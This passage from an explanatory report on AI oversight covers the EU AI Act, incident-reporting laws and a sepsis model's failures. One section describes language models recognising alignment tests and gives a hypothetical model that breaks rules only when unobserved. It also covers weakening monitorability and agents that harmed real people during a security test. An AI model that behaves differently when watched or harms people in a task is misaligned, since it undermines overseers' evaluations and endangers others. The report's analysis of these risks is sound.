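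The Act is much less strict about who checks "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Under *Article 43*, as worded before the 2026 amendments, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and medical devices follow the procedures in medical device law. A company could therefore do its own assessment of a system that rejects job applicants and then sell it, although authorities can still investigate it later.

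Even this self-assessment has been delayed. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those on AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are later than planned, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

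Outsiders also need to know that a system exists before they can ask to examine it. The Dutch and British governments publish records of algorithms that public bodies use, and the AI Act creates a database for high-risk systems across the EU. A company must still register a system that it decides is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but legislators refused, according to the law firm Cooley. Registration lets outsiders challenge a company's claim to be exempt. It is less useful for judging performance, because one entry for a product like Epic's would not show how well it worked at Michigan or which threshold Emory used.

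### When a model recognises a test

A contact tracing app works the same way in a test as in everyday use, provided the phone and settings are the same. Programmers can write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen's did to cheat on diesel emissions, but someone can find the code that does this. A large language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from clues such as an implausible email address or a task that seems designed to provoke misbehaviour.

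The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A second-hand account, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), reports that OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

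A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators who run 1,000 tasks would find 0.8 violations on average, and would have a 45% chance of finding none. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would break the rule about 20 times in 1,000 tasks.

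Real models may not behave this way. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not measure how far the results were wrong. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary work. But evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue after release, even if attestation proves that the company is running the weights that were tested.

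Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by making simulated tools return plausible data. They can also monitor models at work, often by having a second AI system review the first one's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make it possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

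None of this applies to Epic's model, which turns measurements such as blood results and vital signs into a number and cannot detect that it is being tested. A silent test like Mass General Brigham's also uses real patients as they arrive, so it has no artificial cases to detect. Evaluators of language models could copy this by replaying real tasks or sampling real use. That is harder for agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, because the people and software they deal with respond to their actions.

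Realistic tests can also do harm. During a cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how the tests were designed, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

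### Who has to report a failure and act on it

Three recent laws require AI companies to report serious failures. They are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rules | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
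| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate without delay after a report, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These duties address the problem in Japan, where several companies received the report about COCOA but none thought it was their job to assess it.

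The American laws focus on disclosure. Both require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reports on their new models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes these requirements as identical. New York must also set up a way for the public to report incidents. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can make rules. The state's attorney general can enforce the law, but individuals cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance research company. SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

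Both laws could still change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's office may also accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

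The state laws would not have helped Michigan's patients. They cover a few companies with very large models, and risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. They don't apply to a simple formula that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, because it is not a very large model and its errors affect patients one at a time.

The EU's rules cover smaller harms, but the deadline starts to run only once someone notices an incident. At Michigan, each of the 1,709 cases the model missed would have looked like an ordinary patient falling ill, so no single case would have revealed the fault. Users of COCOA likewise could not tell that a warning had failed to arrive. The researchers found the fault at Michigan by comparing thousands of scores with outcomes. A law aimed at this kind of failure would require hospitals or providers to repeat that comparison regularly,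 especially after an update or a change of threshold, and to publish the results.

### Whether testing would make people trust AI more

The European Commission says on its page *AI Act* that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Supporters of open contact tracing apps made similar promises with little evidence.

People could choose whether to install a contact tracing app, but a hospital buys a sepsis model, nurses and doctors respond to its alerts, and the patient may never hear of it. Hospitals were slow to change after an unfavourable test in a leading medical journal, and four years later more organisations were still using version 1 than version 2. Nurses also see for themselves how often alerts are wrong. If seven of every eight patients who trigger an alert do not have sepsis, as at Michigan, staff are likely to start ignoring the alerts, even if the product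 is certified. English users who stopped using the NHS app because they doubted its usefulness behaved similarly.

The app experiments give some reason to expect that labels and assurances about AI would have small effects on the public. Li and colleagues found that design features explained very little of people's willingness to install an app, and in Mexico a general promise about privacy reduced that willingness. If people respond to AI in the same way, a notice that a hospital's software passed an audit might reassure few patients and worry some who had not thought about the risk. However, people may care more about audits of systems they cannot refuse, as in a hospital or a court, than about audits of apps they can choose not to install.

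To find out, researchers could adapt the experiment in which people received randomly varied invitations to install an app. One group of patients would learn only that their hospital uses AI to look for sepsis. A second group would also learn that outside researchers had tested the model. A third would learn the result too, for example that the model catches about 60% of the cases it can score and that most of its alerts are false.
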